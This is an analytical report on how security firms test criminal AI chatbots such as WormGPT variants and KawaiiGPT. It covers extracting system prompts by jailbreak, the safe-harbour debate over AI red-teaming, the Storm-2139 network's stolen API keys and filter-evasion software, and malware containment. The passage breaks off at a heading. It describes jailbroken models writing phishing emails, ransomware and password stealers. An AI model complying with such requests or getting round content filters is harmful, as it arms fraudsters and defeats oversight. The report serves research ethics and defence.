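Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, writes that Cato Networks "gained access" to two Telegram chatbots sold under the WormGPT name. At least one of them required a subscription or a one-off payment, but he doesn't say whether Cato paid for either.

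Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, tested two products in late 2025. One was marketed as WormGPT, and Unit 42 called it WormGPT 4, after its Telegram channel, to distinguish it from other sites using the name. It cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and its website advertised a free trial. Unit 42 doesn't say which option it used. The other product, KawaiiGPT, was free on the code-sharing site GitHub and often took less than five minutes to install.

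Sophos published *Devil's advocate?*, its test of Luciferus, in 2026. The researchers used the Junior subscription, the cheapest on the seller's website at $22. This suggests they paid, but Markovic, who describes the test in detail, doesn't mention a payment.

The sums were probably small, but if another team testing one of these products knew that a trial had been enough, it could save money and avoid paying a criminal. Companies have a reason to be vague about payments, because a seller could use the date and amount to find the researcher's account. But saying only that the company paid for a month would rarely reveal the account, unless the seller had almost no other customers.

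### What they asked for

Kelley's article shows one result from WormGPT, an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice. He found it "remarkably persuasive", but he didn't show it to anyone who might receive such an email, or compare it with one from ChatGPT or a human fraudster. The article therefore establishes that WormGPT would write the email, but its only evidence that the email is persuasive is one experienced person's opinion.

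Cato asked both chatbots for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows computer, and they complied. Simonovich concluded only that they could produce malicious content, which was reasonable, since he doesn't describe running either script.

Unit 42's conclusions went further than its tests. It asked WormGPT 4 for a ransom note and a script to encrypt all the PDF files on a computer. It asked KawaiiGPT for another ransom note, a fake bank email, a script to move from one computer to others on a network, and a script to steal saved emails. Unit 42 calls the encryption script "functional" but doesn't describe running it. That claim calls for caution, because reviewers in the Indiana study found some programs harmless even though they had compiled.

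Unit 42 also writes that its analysis "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs". Asking a chatbot for malware can't confirm that attackers are using it. The other evidence is thin. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, some of whom may have been researchers or just curious, and KawaiiGPT's creator supplied the figure of more than 500 registered users.

Sophos did the smallest code test, a single request, and described it the most carefully. Its researchers said they had not run the program and could not confirm the seller's claims about performance and privacy.

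| Company and product | How it got access | Did it pay? | What it requested | Did it run the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlashNext, WormGPT | Through a forum | Not stated | A fraudulent email | No code in the published test |
| Cato, two WormGPT variants | Through Telegram | Not stated | Phishing emails and password-stealing scripts | Not stated |
| Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT 4 | Not stated; a free trial existed | Not stated | An encryption script and a ransom note | Not stated |
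| Palo Alto Networks, KawaiiGPT | Free on GitHub | Nothing to pay | A phishing email, two attack scripts and a ransom note | Not stated |
| Sophos, Luciferus | Junior subscription | Not stated in Markovic's account | A program for controlling a computer remotely | No |

None of the reports by SlashNext, Cato and Unit 42 describes giving the same requests to a model that anyone can download, which would be an obvious control. If a free model writes an equally good script, the criminal product adds little except convenience. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from the product and how much from AI models in general.

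### Identifying the backend model

Cato's most useful finding was whose models powered the two criminal chatbots it tested. Simonovich first asked each chatbot who it was, then requested phishing emails and scripts. Finally, he used jailbreaks to make the chatbots reveal their instructions.

The first chatbot's replies named Grok as its underlying model, and after a few days Cato also extracted its system prompt. A few days later Cato extracted a different prompt, to which the seller had added instructions against revealing it. Those instructions would make the next researcher's job harder. Cato's questions may have alerted the seller, or another customer may have tried the same trick.

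The second chatbot had instructions not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". It also recited details of Mixtral's design, such as how many of its specialised parts, called experts, work on each piece of text. The instruction is good evidence that the chatbot ran on Mixtral, because a seller has little reason to mention Mixtral in another model's instructions. The technical details are weaker evidence, since Mixtral's design is public and another model could repeat them. Simonovich also thought the seller had probably trained the model further on illicit data, but he reports no test of that. He could have started by comparing its answers with those of an ordinary copy of Mixtral.

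Cato could have ordered its questions better. It asked one chatbot for a phishing email and a password stealer before learning that the chatbot used Grok, and those requests went through the seller's xAI account. Simonovich also doesn't mention telling xAI or Mistral what he found.

Unit 42 did not identify the model behind WormGPT 4, and its sellers would not say whether it was a jailbreak. KawaiiGPT's creator claimed to have built a custom model, but discussed running costs and mentioned Grok and Claude in a Telegram update that Unit 42 reproduced. This suggests, but does not prove, that KawaiiGPT is a wrapper rather than a custom model.

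Unit 42 shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange information to improve their products. This probably helped the group's customers, but it is a poor substitute for telling the developer of the backend model, if there is one, because only the developer can cut off access.

### The study of leaked source code

In a study that Коммерсантъ reported in December 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO University found the ordinary Mistral model inside a "hacker AI" by reading leaked source code instead of reviewing the product as customers.

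The leak revealed information that researchers couldn't have obtained by buying the tool. Only about 5% of registered users had paid, a figure that customers never see and that a seller would have every reason to inflate. The code also showed that some advertised functions had never existed. A customer who got an error from the port scanner might have concluded that it was temporarily broken or worked only on a more expensive plan.

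A subscription would have shown whether the service delivered anything to a new customer and whether it still matched the leaked code. It would also have shown how well the chatbot answered, and whether telling it to pose as unrestricted stopped it from refusing. But researchers can download Mistral's open-weight models. With the right version and the leaked instructions, they could rebuild much of the service on their own computers and test its answers there, which leaves rather little to learn from paying the seller.

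Sellers sometimes offer the code itself. Unit 42 found that customers of WormGPT 4 could buy its full source code. Buying it would give a team several of the advantages of a leak, but not a reliable count of customers. The seller would also probably receive more than the price of a one-month subscription.

#### Whose data is in the leak

Researchers can read a leak without paying the seller, but doing so raises other ethical problems. Source code doesn't normally contain a count of paying users, so the analysts probably had some customer records as well. Коммерсантъ doesn't say how the material got out, where the analysts found it or what they did with any personal data.

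Some of the registered users presumably wanted to commit crimes, and others may have been teenagers, journalists or researchers. Counting them harms no one, but reading their messages or publishing their names could. A team that needs only the totals should delete the other data or never copy it.

In October 2026, Ahmed reported in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* that SOCRadar had found seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware groups. The servers held the criminals' conversations with AI, stolen credentials and 46 builds of file-encrypting software. The conversations are better evidence of what criminals want from AI than any test purchase, because a researcher who buys a chatbot sees only their own questions. But researchers who find stolen credentials have to make sure the owners are warned, as those who took over the Torpig botnet did. They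 may also have to explain to the police what they were doing on a criminal's server.

How the researchers obtained the material matters too. ThreatDown needed only the code of Kriminal's public website, so no insider had to leak it and no hacker had to steal it. A team that downloads a leak that is already public does not cause the leak. But if it pays an insider for the code, or praises a hacker in exchange for it, it is trading with a criminal, just as it would be if it bought the tool from its seller.

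The press accounts of the Positive Technologies and ITMO study don't name the service, so outsiders can't check the finding, but the study also gave the seller no publicity. A single leaked product can't show how common such fakes are.

### Selling protection against the threat

SlashNext's article ends by offering readers a personalised demonstration of its product. Most of the advice in Cato's report is about using Cato's products, and Unit 42 recommends a Palo Alto Networks security assessment near the beginning and again at the end of its own report. Companies are entitled to sell their products, but doing so gives them the incentive to exaggerate that Hughes and colleagues warned about.

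In Security Boulevard's *SlashNext Report Shows How Cybercriminals Use Generative AI* (2023), SlashNext's chief executive, Patrick Harr, said that no amount of training was likely to teach people to detect such emails, and that defenders needed AI to fight AI. Yet the article he was discussing, by Kelley, recommended extensive and regularly updated staff training as its first safeguard. The Indiana survey also casts doubt on Harr's claim, because wary participants recognised most of the criminal tools' phishing emails.

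Certo, which makes phone security software, tested Venice.ai, a commercial chatbot that runs open models without the usual moderation. The findings in Certo's *Unleashed AI* include an advertisement, which says that Venice.ai makes malicious apps easy to build and that "Certo makes it easy to detect them".

Security companies' commercial interest doesn't always lead them to raise alarm about criminal AI. In *Hype vs. Reality*, a Trend Micro report, Sancho and Ciancaglini asked whether AI was disrupting the criminal underground as it had disrupted industry, and answered "No." Sophos researchers read four criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* and described some of the AI tools that people were building there as redundant or superfluous. ReliaQuest had written about brands such as FraudGPT, but concluded in 2026 that criminals were putting more effort into mainstream and open-weight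 models. All three companies sell security products or services, as does Positive Technologies.

The reports may disagree partly because their researchers used different methods. The more sceptical reports relied largely on forums or leaks, whereas SlashNext, Unit 42 and Certo tried the products and based their warnings on the results. A researcher who asks a criminal chatbot for a phishing email will usually get one, and a page of malicious code looks frightening in a screenshot. Researchers who read forums are more likely to find that customers are disappointed or uninterested.

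Companies also choose which tests to publish, and a chatbot that writes ransomware makes a better article than a lost payment. The reports by SlashNext, Cato and Unit 42 mention no failed orders, while the Indiana team reported three. If companies have had orders fail and not reported them, their published tests make the market look more reliable than it is.

News sites can spread a company's claims without testing them. Security Boulevard carried the SlashNext article, including its product demonstration. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) describes a darknet chatbot in the words of Resecurity, the security company that found it, including phrases such as "our HUNTER team". It reports that the chatbot is already popular among criminals and warns of new threats around the Winter Olympics and the football World Cup. A reader who sees the same claim on several sites may mistake the repetition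 for independent confirmation.

### How WormGPT became a brand

According to Krebs on Security (2023), WormGPT's seller complained on the product's Telegram channel at the end of July 2023 that the media had treated it unfairly. The seller wrote, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!", although the product had been advertised to criminals. Its maker spoke of a "bright future" for WormGPT and of returning to legal work.

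On 8 August Krebs named WormGPT's maker. The chatbot closed the same day, and its developers blamed the publicity, Simonovich reports. It had stayed open through weeks of articles about what it could do. The timing suggests that naming the maker did more to close it than testing the product did, though the developers complained about media exposure in general. Naming someone is also much riskier than testing a product, because a mistake could ruin an innocent person.

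The WormGPT name outlasted the original tool. Simonovich found new sellers using it in October 2024 and February 2025, and WormGPT 4 followed in September 2025. These later versions did not need to share any code with the original, which used GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Simonovich calls WormGPT a recognisable brand for uncensored models, and Unit 42 thinks the original established both the brand and the demand for such models.

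It is hard to say how much of this the researchers caused. The seller was already advertising on a large hacking forum, and criminals had noticed ChatGPT on their own. Without WormGPT, the later sellers might have offered the same wrappers under another name. But sellers learned from these early products that wrapping a model is cheap and that "a slick name sells", as Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* puts it. Security companies and journalists made the WormGPT name famous, which gave free publicity to the people who later used it.

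Fame also affects which tools get tested next. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* describes experiments with the "most widely discussed" uncensored models. This choice makes sense if readers want to know about products they have heard of, but it also makes sellers who attract attention more likely to get a free review, which brings them more attention.

Researchers can also mistake a new chatbot for an older one with the same name. In 2026 Trellix could not determine what model was behind a chatbot called DarkGPT, according to Red Sky Alliance. OpenAI has retired the model behind the DarkGPT that the Indiana team tested, so the newer product must use a different one, and the old test results don't show how well it works.

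#### Whether to print the name

Security companies normally name malware so that defenders can recognise it and compare what they know. A chatbot's name is much less useful to defenders because a phishing email doesn't show which chatbot wrote it, so a company can't use the name WormGPT to block emails written with it. The backend model's developer does need the name, and the police or a website that hosts the tool may need it too, but a researcher can tell them privately.

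There are exceptions, such as when a company wants to look for KawaiiGPT on its employees' computers. Other researchers also need to know whether they are testing the same product, and a laboratory could give them a way to check if they ask.

How a report describes a tool matters as well as whether it names it. Unit 42 printed WormGPT 4's price list and called the product cheap, easy to use and capable of producing functional ransomware. Unit 42 meant this as a warning, but a would-be criminal could read it as a favourable review. The company could have reported the price range and the kind of code it received without identifying the product.

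Naming a fraudulent criminal chatbot in a review might help criminals. The review should drive customers away from the seller, but most of those customers want to commit crimes, and the warning might lead them to abandon a useless product for one that works. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told Scientific American that scammers often cheat inexperienced criminals of this kind.

### Who decides inside a company

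At Indiana, an ethics board approved the study before the researchers bought anything. SlashNext, Cato and Unit 42 don't say who approved their tests, or mention an ethics review or rules of engagement. Careful lawyers may have reviewed the tests, but a company lawyer's job is to protect the company, and that review may not have covered lawful harm to other people.

Financial regulators have written standards for some threat-intelligence work. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme and a similar European framework, TIBER-EU, cover tests in which a financial institution has outsiders study its likely attackers and then imitate them against its live systems. Neither covers a security company that buys a chatbot on its own initiative and writes about it, so a company's work for banks under these schemes doesn't show that it handled the chatbot purchase well.

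A company could set up its own small review, ideally with somebody from outside the research and sales departments. That person could ask why a free trial or a downloaded model isn't enough, and read the draft before publication to check that words like "functional" describe something the researchers tested.

The company could then use about a paragraph of its published report to state whether it paid, who approved the test, how many requests it made, whether anyone ran the code and whether it told the backend developer. Sophos disclosed in less than a sentence that it hadn't run the Luciferus code, which helped readers judge the strength of the evidence more than another screenshot would have.

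## Probing jailbroken commercial models and services built on stolen accounts

When Cato Networks asked a WormGPT-branded chatbot for a password stealer, the request went to xAI's Grok through the seller's account. Cato could have sent the same request to Grok from its own account, or to an uncensored model on its own computer. The three routes might have produced similar answers, but they differ in whose permission Cato would lack and who pays.

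| | Jailbreaking a model on one's own account | Querying a service that runs on a stolen key | Running an uncensored model on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permission is missing | The developer's, if its terms forbid the test | The account holder's and the developer's | Usually nobody's, if the licence allows the test |
| Who pays for the query | The researcher | The account holder | The researcher, in hardware and electricity |
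| Does a criminal gain? | No | Yes, unless access is free | No |
| Main risk to the researcher | A closed account or a lawsuit | A claim of unauthorised access | Laws on the output itself |
| What the test shows | How well the developer's safeguards hold | What the seller's customers get | What a criminal could do without a seller |

Some wrappers don't seem to rely on stolen accounts. A query to Kriminal, for example, may break xAI's rules, but it probably doesn't add to a stranger's bill, because Kriminal's operators apparently pay xAI themselves.

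### Jailbreaking a model on one's own account

A team studying a wrapper has a good reason to jailbreak the backend model directly, since a public jailbreak may produce much the same malware as the wrapper. The Indiana researchers found this with GPT-3.5.

The obstacle is usually the developer's terms. In March 2024, 23 people, mostly academics, described the problem and proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They wrote that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaking even for research. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many accounts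 were suspended or why.

The case they do describe involved Midjourney, an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist who later joined the group, had helped show that it could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or a refund. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

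Losing access matters more to a university laboratory than losing the fee, because the same account may support all its other AI research. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers therefore choose milder tests, wait for somebody else to go first, or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people already doing such research, so, as they acknowledge, it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

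Researchers also feared lawsuits. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". In February 2024 OpenAI argued in court that *The New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright case. Neither example involves a researcher asking for malware, but a university lawyer would still consider them.

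#### The two protections

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their access as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and waive any terms that prohibited the research. It would bring no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

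In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The group's most important condition was that the company must not be the only one to judge whether researchers had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves.

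A company that promises not to sue can still close a researcher's account, so the group also wanted a technical safe harbour. One version would let universities and other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. In another version, researchers would register their plans with the developer and could appeal to an independent reviewer if the developer suspended them.

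Neither promise would protect a researcher from prosecution. A company can give up its own legal claims, but it can't make an illegal image legal. Longpre and colleagues say only governments could provide protection from prosecution.

#### Would criminals claim to be researchers?

The group answers this worry by proposing that protection depend on what people did, not on who they said they were. A fraudster who jailbroke a chatbot to write phishing emails would have broken the rules, so the company could still sue. In that sense, a developer gives up little by making the legal promise, because it waives only claims against people who behaved well.

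The argument is weaker for accounts. If a criminal's account stays open during a review, the criminal can keep collecting malware, and closing the account later won't take that malware back. The proposal would therefore let the company suspend any suspicious account whose owner hasn't registered. For a registered account, the company would check whether the owner belonged to a recognised institution and whether the requests matched the plan.

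Those checks would stop most criminals but also exclude some honest researchers. The group's examples of acceptable institutions are major universities and established non-profit laboratories. They don't include security companies such as Cato, and an independent artist like Southen might not have qualified either. Longpre and colleagues accept that the trade-off needs more evidence.

### What developers have offered

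OpenAI read a draft of the proposal and, before it was published, extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the group still found the scope unclear. Cohere, another developer, already allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers immediately reported any prohibited output and used it only to document the attack.

Most of the other protections available in March 2024 covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. Several developers also ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Getting a chatbot to write ransomware may not count as a bug under a policy limited to traditional security flaws, even though the developer should know it is possible.

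Vetted access can suit such research better. A developer reviews applicants and gives approved ones permissions, tools or credit that other customers don't get. A team comparing a wrapper with its backend model would ideally have written approval that specifically mentions malware requests. But the developer decides who gets access, and could favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and some applicants elsewhere in the field never heard back.

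A year after the proposal, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Several of these researchers had also written the proposal, so they were measuring companies against a standard they had helped to set.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard wording called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that it is meant to build on the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy and HackerOne's earlier wording for security research. HackerOne keeps separate statements for AI research and security research, which is sensible because a jailbreak often doesn't involve breaking into a system. Such a statement protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.

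A researcher planning a test in late 2026 therefore can't rely on an industry-wide promise. They need to read the developer's current policy, check whether it covers jailbreaks and protects the account from suspension, and keep a dated copy. If the policy is vague, an email from the developer approving the test would be much better evidence of permission than a general statement that the company welcomes research.

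Even a generous policy probably wouldn't cover queries sent through a criminal wrapper. The 2024 proposal limits researchers to systems that the developer has listed, and a seller's chatbot is not the developer's system. The proposal also forbids them from intentionally using other people's data, and a stolen key belongs to someone else.

### The US Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also sought protection from the US government. Section 1201 of the DMCA bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, on the Copyright Office's advice, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in AI models, and supporters including HackerOne asked for it to cover other harmful output too.

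The request had support within the federal government. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration backed an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of the research. Opponents included the licensors of copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, who feared that a broad exemption would cover players containing AI.

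In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommended refusing the exemption. The office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full. The office called the research socially important but concluded that section 1201 was not preventing it. The obstacles were the platforms' terms and their power to close accounts, which a copyright exemption could not change.

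The office's reasoning about jailbreaks is more encouraging than the refusal. Section 1201 applies to measures that require some information or process, such as a password, to access a work. The office found that a chatbot's safeguards don't work this way, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through them. Even if they did, using a jailbreak prompt didn't seem to be circumvention. Neither did opening a new account after a ban, though the office said it was not approving of this. Breaking into the login system could be circumvention.

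The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the decision a partial win, which seems right. Researchers were told they don't need an exemption, which is better for them than being found undeserving of one. But the office was advising the Librarian on limited evidence, and a court could disagree. Developers can also still sue for breach of their terms or under the CFAA.

The next round of exemptions is under way, with first comments due on 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). An exemption still wouldn't stop a developer from closing a researcher's account.

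### Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen access

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. That December Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website that was important to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The account that follows is Microsoft's and presents only one side of the case.

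Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network, which the company calls Storm-2139, into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, and providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several price levels. Microsoft says the network collected login credentials that customers had left exposed in public. In its court filing, Microsoft says more cautiously that nobody knows exactly how the defendants got all the keys. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys in their code, and thieves have tools that search for them.

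Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the service worked. Users typed a description of a picture into a simple program, without having to write any code. The program sent the request to an intermediary server, which passed it to Microsoft with a paying customer's stolen key, as if the customer had sent it, and then returned the picture. The software also tried to stop Microsoft's safeguards from rewording requests, and told users when a filter had blocked one.

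The harm spread well beyond Microsoft. The defendants took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used up credit those customers had paid for. Users generated thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. One defendant also appeared to have stolen Google keys. Microsoft spent months investigating. The images carried a hidden label identifying its service as their source, though the network's software could remove the label.

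After the court papers became public, people in the network's online channels posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, in some cases with photographs. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, blaming one another. One claimed that a single intermediary service had more than 3,500 users, though that number deserves little weight. Retaliation is a real risk for a small research team, which has less protection than Microsoft.

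### A researcher's query to a stolen account

If a researcher had bought access from one of these providers to see whether it worked, each request would have used some of the victim's credit. A few short text prompts might cost the victim only cents, but images and long automated tests cost more. The Indiana team collected an average of about 123 answers from each criminal service it tested, which is a reasonable sample for measuring quality but a lot of queries to charge to a stranger.

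A researcher who tests safeguards through a stolen account could add to the evidence of abuse against the innocent business that owns it. According to Microsoft, Azure's monitoring looked for repeated prohibited requests, and staff could review the ones it flagged. If they confirmed abuse, Microsoft emailed the customer and might cut off access for severe or continued abuse. Losing the service for a day could cost the business far more than the researcher's queries did.

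#### Unauthorised access

Researchers who send only harmless prompts through a stolen account still face legal risk, because they are using the account without authorisation. Three of the users Microsoft sued, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, did not seem to have generated anything that violated its terms. Microsoft left them out of its racketeering and trademark claims but still accused them of unauthorised access under the CFAA.

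A small bill doesn't necessarily protect a researcher either. The CFAA claim required Microsoft to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft said its staff and lawyers had spent months on the case, at a cost well above that amount. A researcher whose queries cost 30 cents might add very little to such an investigation, but those queries would still be part of what the company had to investigate.

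Microsoft also sued under section 1201 of the DMCA. As an alternative to its actual losses, it asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. At those rates, 50 test queries would come to $10,000 to $125,000.

That claim may be harder to win. Two months before Microsoft sued, the U.S. Copyright Office had noted that most federal district courts did not regard the unauthorised use of a valid password as circumvention. A stolen API key is also a valid credential used without authorisation. Microsoft could reply that the defendants did more than use the keys, since it alleges that their software altered requests and got around the content filters. Even if Microsoft lost on this point, researchers would have little reason for comfort, because the CFAA claim doesn't depend on it.

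#### What the researcher can know

Microsoft alleges that the users knew what they were doing, but an honest researcher may not know that a service runs on stolen accounts. A seller who advertises a "private model" is unlikely to mention a stolen key, and the customer sees only the chatbot's answers. Someone who sends one harmless prompt with no reason to suspect theft is in a much better position, morally and probably legally, than someone who continues after finding out. The Justice Department's charging policy would not protect the person who continues.

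A price far below the developer's own, or unlimited use of several companies' best models for one small fee, is a warning sign that someone other than the seller may be paying for access. Sudden interruptions may mean that a developer has cancelled a key, or only that the seller's server is unreliable. A link to the seller's own billing page, like the one ThreatDown found in Kriminal's code, suggests that the seller is paying. None of these signs is conclusive, and a seller can switch from a paid account to a stolen key from one day to the next.

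Identifying the model behind a service doesn't show whose account it runs on, but researchers can then ask the model's developer, who can look up the account. If they identify the model from public code or a leak, they add no charges to a victim's account.

#### Reducing the harm

If public evidence points to a particular developer, the researcher can contact it before sending any query. The two could agree on a harmless but unusual sentence and a time to send it. The developer would then search its records for the sentence and see which account it came through. The test still uses one query, and it fails if the service rewrites the prompt or the developer keeps no record. But when it works, the researcher doesn't have to guess where the query went, and the account holder suffers almost no harm.

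If the developer finds a stolen key, it should cancel the key and tell the owner, even though this may end the study. The seller may replace it with another customer's key. Resuming the study would then charge a second victim, so the team needs a new check and can't rely on its old permission alone.

Sometimes the team can identify the backend only by sending a few queries. It should then set a limit in advance, perhaps ten short questions with short answers, because developers usually charge by the amount of text. It should not automate the queries, request images or repeat a question just to improve the statistics. If it reaches the limit without an answer, it should stop and report that the backend is unknown. The team should keep confidential information out of its prompts, because Storm-2139's intermediary server recorded what users typed.

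Researchers should first contact the developer on the day they suspect a stolen key. Microsoft said in 2025 that Azure kept prompts and output for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and kept none for certain approved customers. If researchers wait until publication, the developer may have nothing left to search. The first message should include the times and wording of the researchers' queries, so that the developer can separate them from the criminals' and correct the bill.

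Often the team can finish its work without the stolen account. If it has learned the seller's hidden instructions, it can rebuild the wrapper on its own account, with the developer's permission, and send the harmful requests there. Comparing the copy's answers with a few harmless ones already collected from the service would help show how closely the two match. The team can't do this if the developer refuses all such tests, which is a practical argument for the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

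### Running an uncensored model locally

An uncensored open-weight model avoids nearly all these problems. No criminal receives a fee or a sign of demand. The queries run on the researcher's own machine, so they don't charge a stolen account or access a developer's server. The researcher must still isolate the model's output and obey the licence, and an illegal image is still illegal if a local model generates it.

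Researchers chose open models for these reasons well before 2026. Longpre and colleagues wrote that Meta's Llama 2 was popular for such tests partly because researchers could run it at home without the risk of losing an account. In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office likewise noted that supporters of the exemption could not point to any research on open models that section 1201 had held back.

A local model is also better for research. A commercial developer can change or withdraw a model during a study, while a downloaded copy stays the same. Researchers can also examine the local model's internal activity and compare the uncensored version with the original. When a commercial chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model, a separate filter or the website, and a wrapper adds the seller's own rules. If a local model has no added filters, a refusal can come only from the model.

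The same simplicity means the test leaves out most of the criminal product. It can't show whether a seller delivers anything after payment, which model the service uses this month, or whether its jailbreak still works. It also doesn't cover support, reliability or what happens to customers' prompts. Even if the seller claims to use the same open model, the service may run a compressed copy, a different version or extra instructions that change the answers.

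If a free model running locally on an ordinary computer writes working malware, criminals don't need to buy a chatbot to get it, and closing one seller won't remove the ability. If the local model fails, the paid service might still succeed, because it may use a stronger commercial model. Removing a model's refusals can also damage its other abilities, so the researcher should give the original version some harmless programming tasks of similar difficulty. If the original does much better, the failure may reflect how somebody uncensored the model more than what AI can do for a criminal.

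## Running the tool without letting it reach anyone else

Running an uncensored model locally avoids the criminal seller, but the researcher will still have working malware if the model writes it. A program bought from a criminal may itself be malicious, and an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use websites by itself) may attack somebody without another prompt. Malware researchers worked on containment long before anyone sold a criminal chatbot, but it fails easily, as several AI companies found out in 2026.

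### Why malware needs some contact with the outside

Much malware does little until it receives instructions from its operators. If researchers cut it off from the internet completely, the instructions can't arrive, and the researchers learn hardly anything about what it does. If they leave the connection open, the infected computer may send real spam or attack real websites.

Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues described a middle way in *GQ* (2011), named after a system they had run for six years. Its uses included infiltrating the Storm botnet.

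GQ kept infected machines on their own network, behind a gateway that all their traffic had to pass through. Whenever a machine tried to open a connection, a separate computer called the containment server could allow it, block it, slow it down, send it to another address or change its contents. It could also divert the connection to a "sink", a server inside the laboratory that took the place of the real destination. Another filter capped the number of connections, whatever the containment server allowed.

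The researchers first ran each new sample with all its traffic diverted to the sink and looked at what it had tried to send. Then they allowed only what seemed to be requests for instructions, as narrowly as they could, and ran the sample again. They repeated this until only the link to the controllers was open. They didn't allow all web traffic, because malware may use the web both to receive orders and to attack websites. One activity report shows that GQ let a spam program called Grum make 682 connections to its controller and diverted 144,997 email connections to the sink.

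With Storm, this caution blocked attacks on websites. The team diverted all outgoing traffic except command traffic from its relay computers, although articles at the time often stated that such computers did nothing malicious themselves. In June 2008, the team noticed somebody trying to use its machines to plant malicious code on websites.

Even a tiny exception could cause trouble. A spam program called Waledac stopped working unless it received the greeting of a real Google mail server, so the researchers let it send one test message, which they thought looked innocent. The message did little harm, but Google recognised a telltale word in the program's greeting, and the laboratory's internet addresses ended up on a blocklist.

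Total isolation does have the advantage that other people can repeat the experiment. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that malware's behaviour depends on outside servers the researcher doesn't control, so the same sample may do something different next week.

Kreibich and colleagues wrote that tight containment in their system, GQ, could guarantee the safety of others even when an experiment failed. That seems too strong. They assumed that malware could not break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and they had no automatic way to check that their rules worked. They also quoted the researchers behind Botlab, a similar system, who had stopped analysing new malware because even a harmless-looking command might make other infected computers send harmful traffic. GQ reduces that danger but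 can't remove it, because the command channel is the one thing it leaves open.

### Rules for malware experiments

In 2012, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, including two of GQ's designers, published guidelines for this kind of work in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*. They also checked 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 against the guidelines. Containment was relevant to 28 of the papers, and 71% of those didn't mention it. In two papers, the researchers said they had deliberately used none. Some of the teams that didn't mention containment may have been careful but lacked space to describe it, but readers had no way to tell.

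Their safety rule is to contain the malware and describe how it was contained. At a minimum, researchers should redirect spam and attempts to infect other computers, and detect and suppress attempts to overload websites. They should also explain how containment may have changed the malware's behaviour and, ideally, report any breaches.

A second rule is to consider giving malware internet access, because malware often hides its real behaviour when it is offline. Researchers who simulate the internet instead should describe what the simulation leaves out. A third rule is to place the monitoring where the malware can't interfere with it, for example outside the virtual machine.

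Rossow and colleagues followed the same approach in their own tests. They let command traffic out, sent attacks to decoy machines in the laboratory, and limited bandwidth and the number of connections. Only about 40% of their 10,670 samples produced any network traffic. They usually stopped a sample after 15 minutes of silence, so some of the silent ones might have acted later. Seeing nothing suspicious in the first 15 minutes after installing a criminal AI program is therefore very little evidence that it is safe.

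### When AI companies' tests reached real systems

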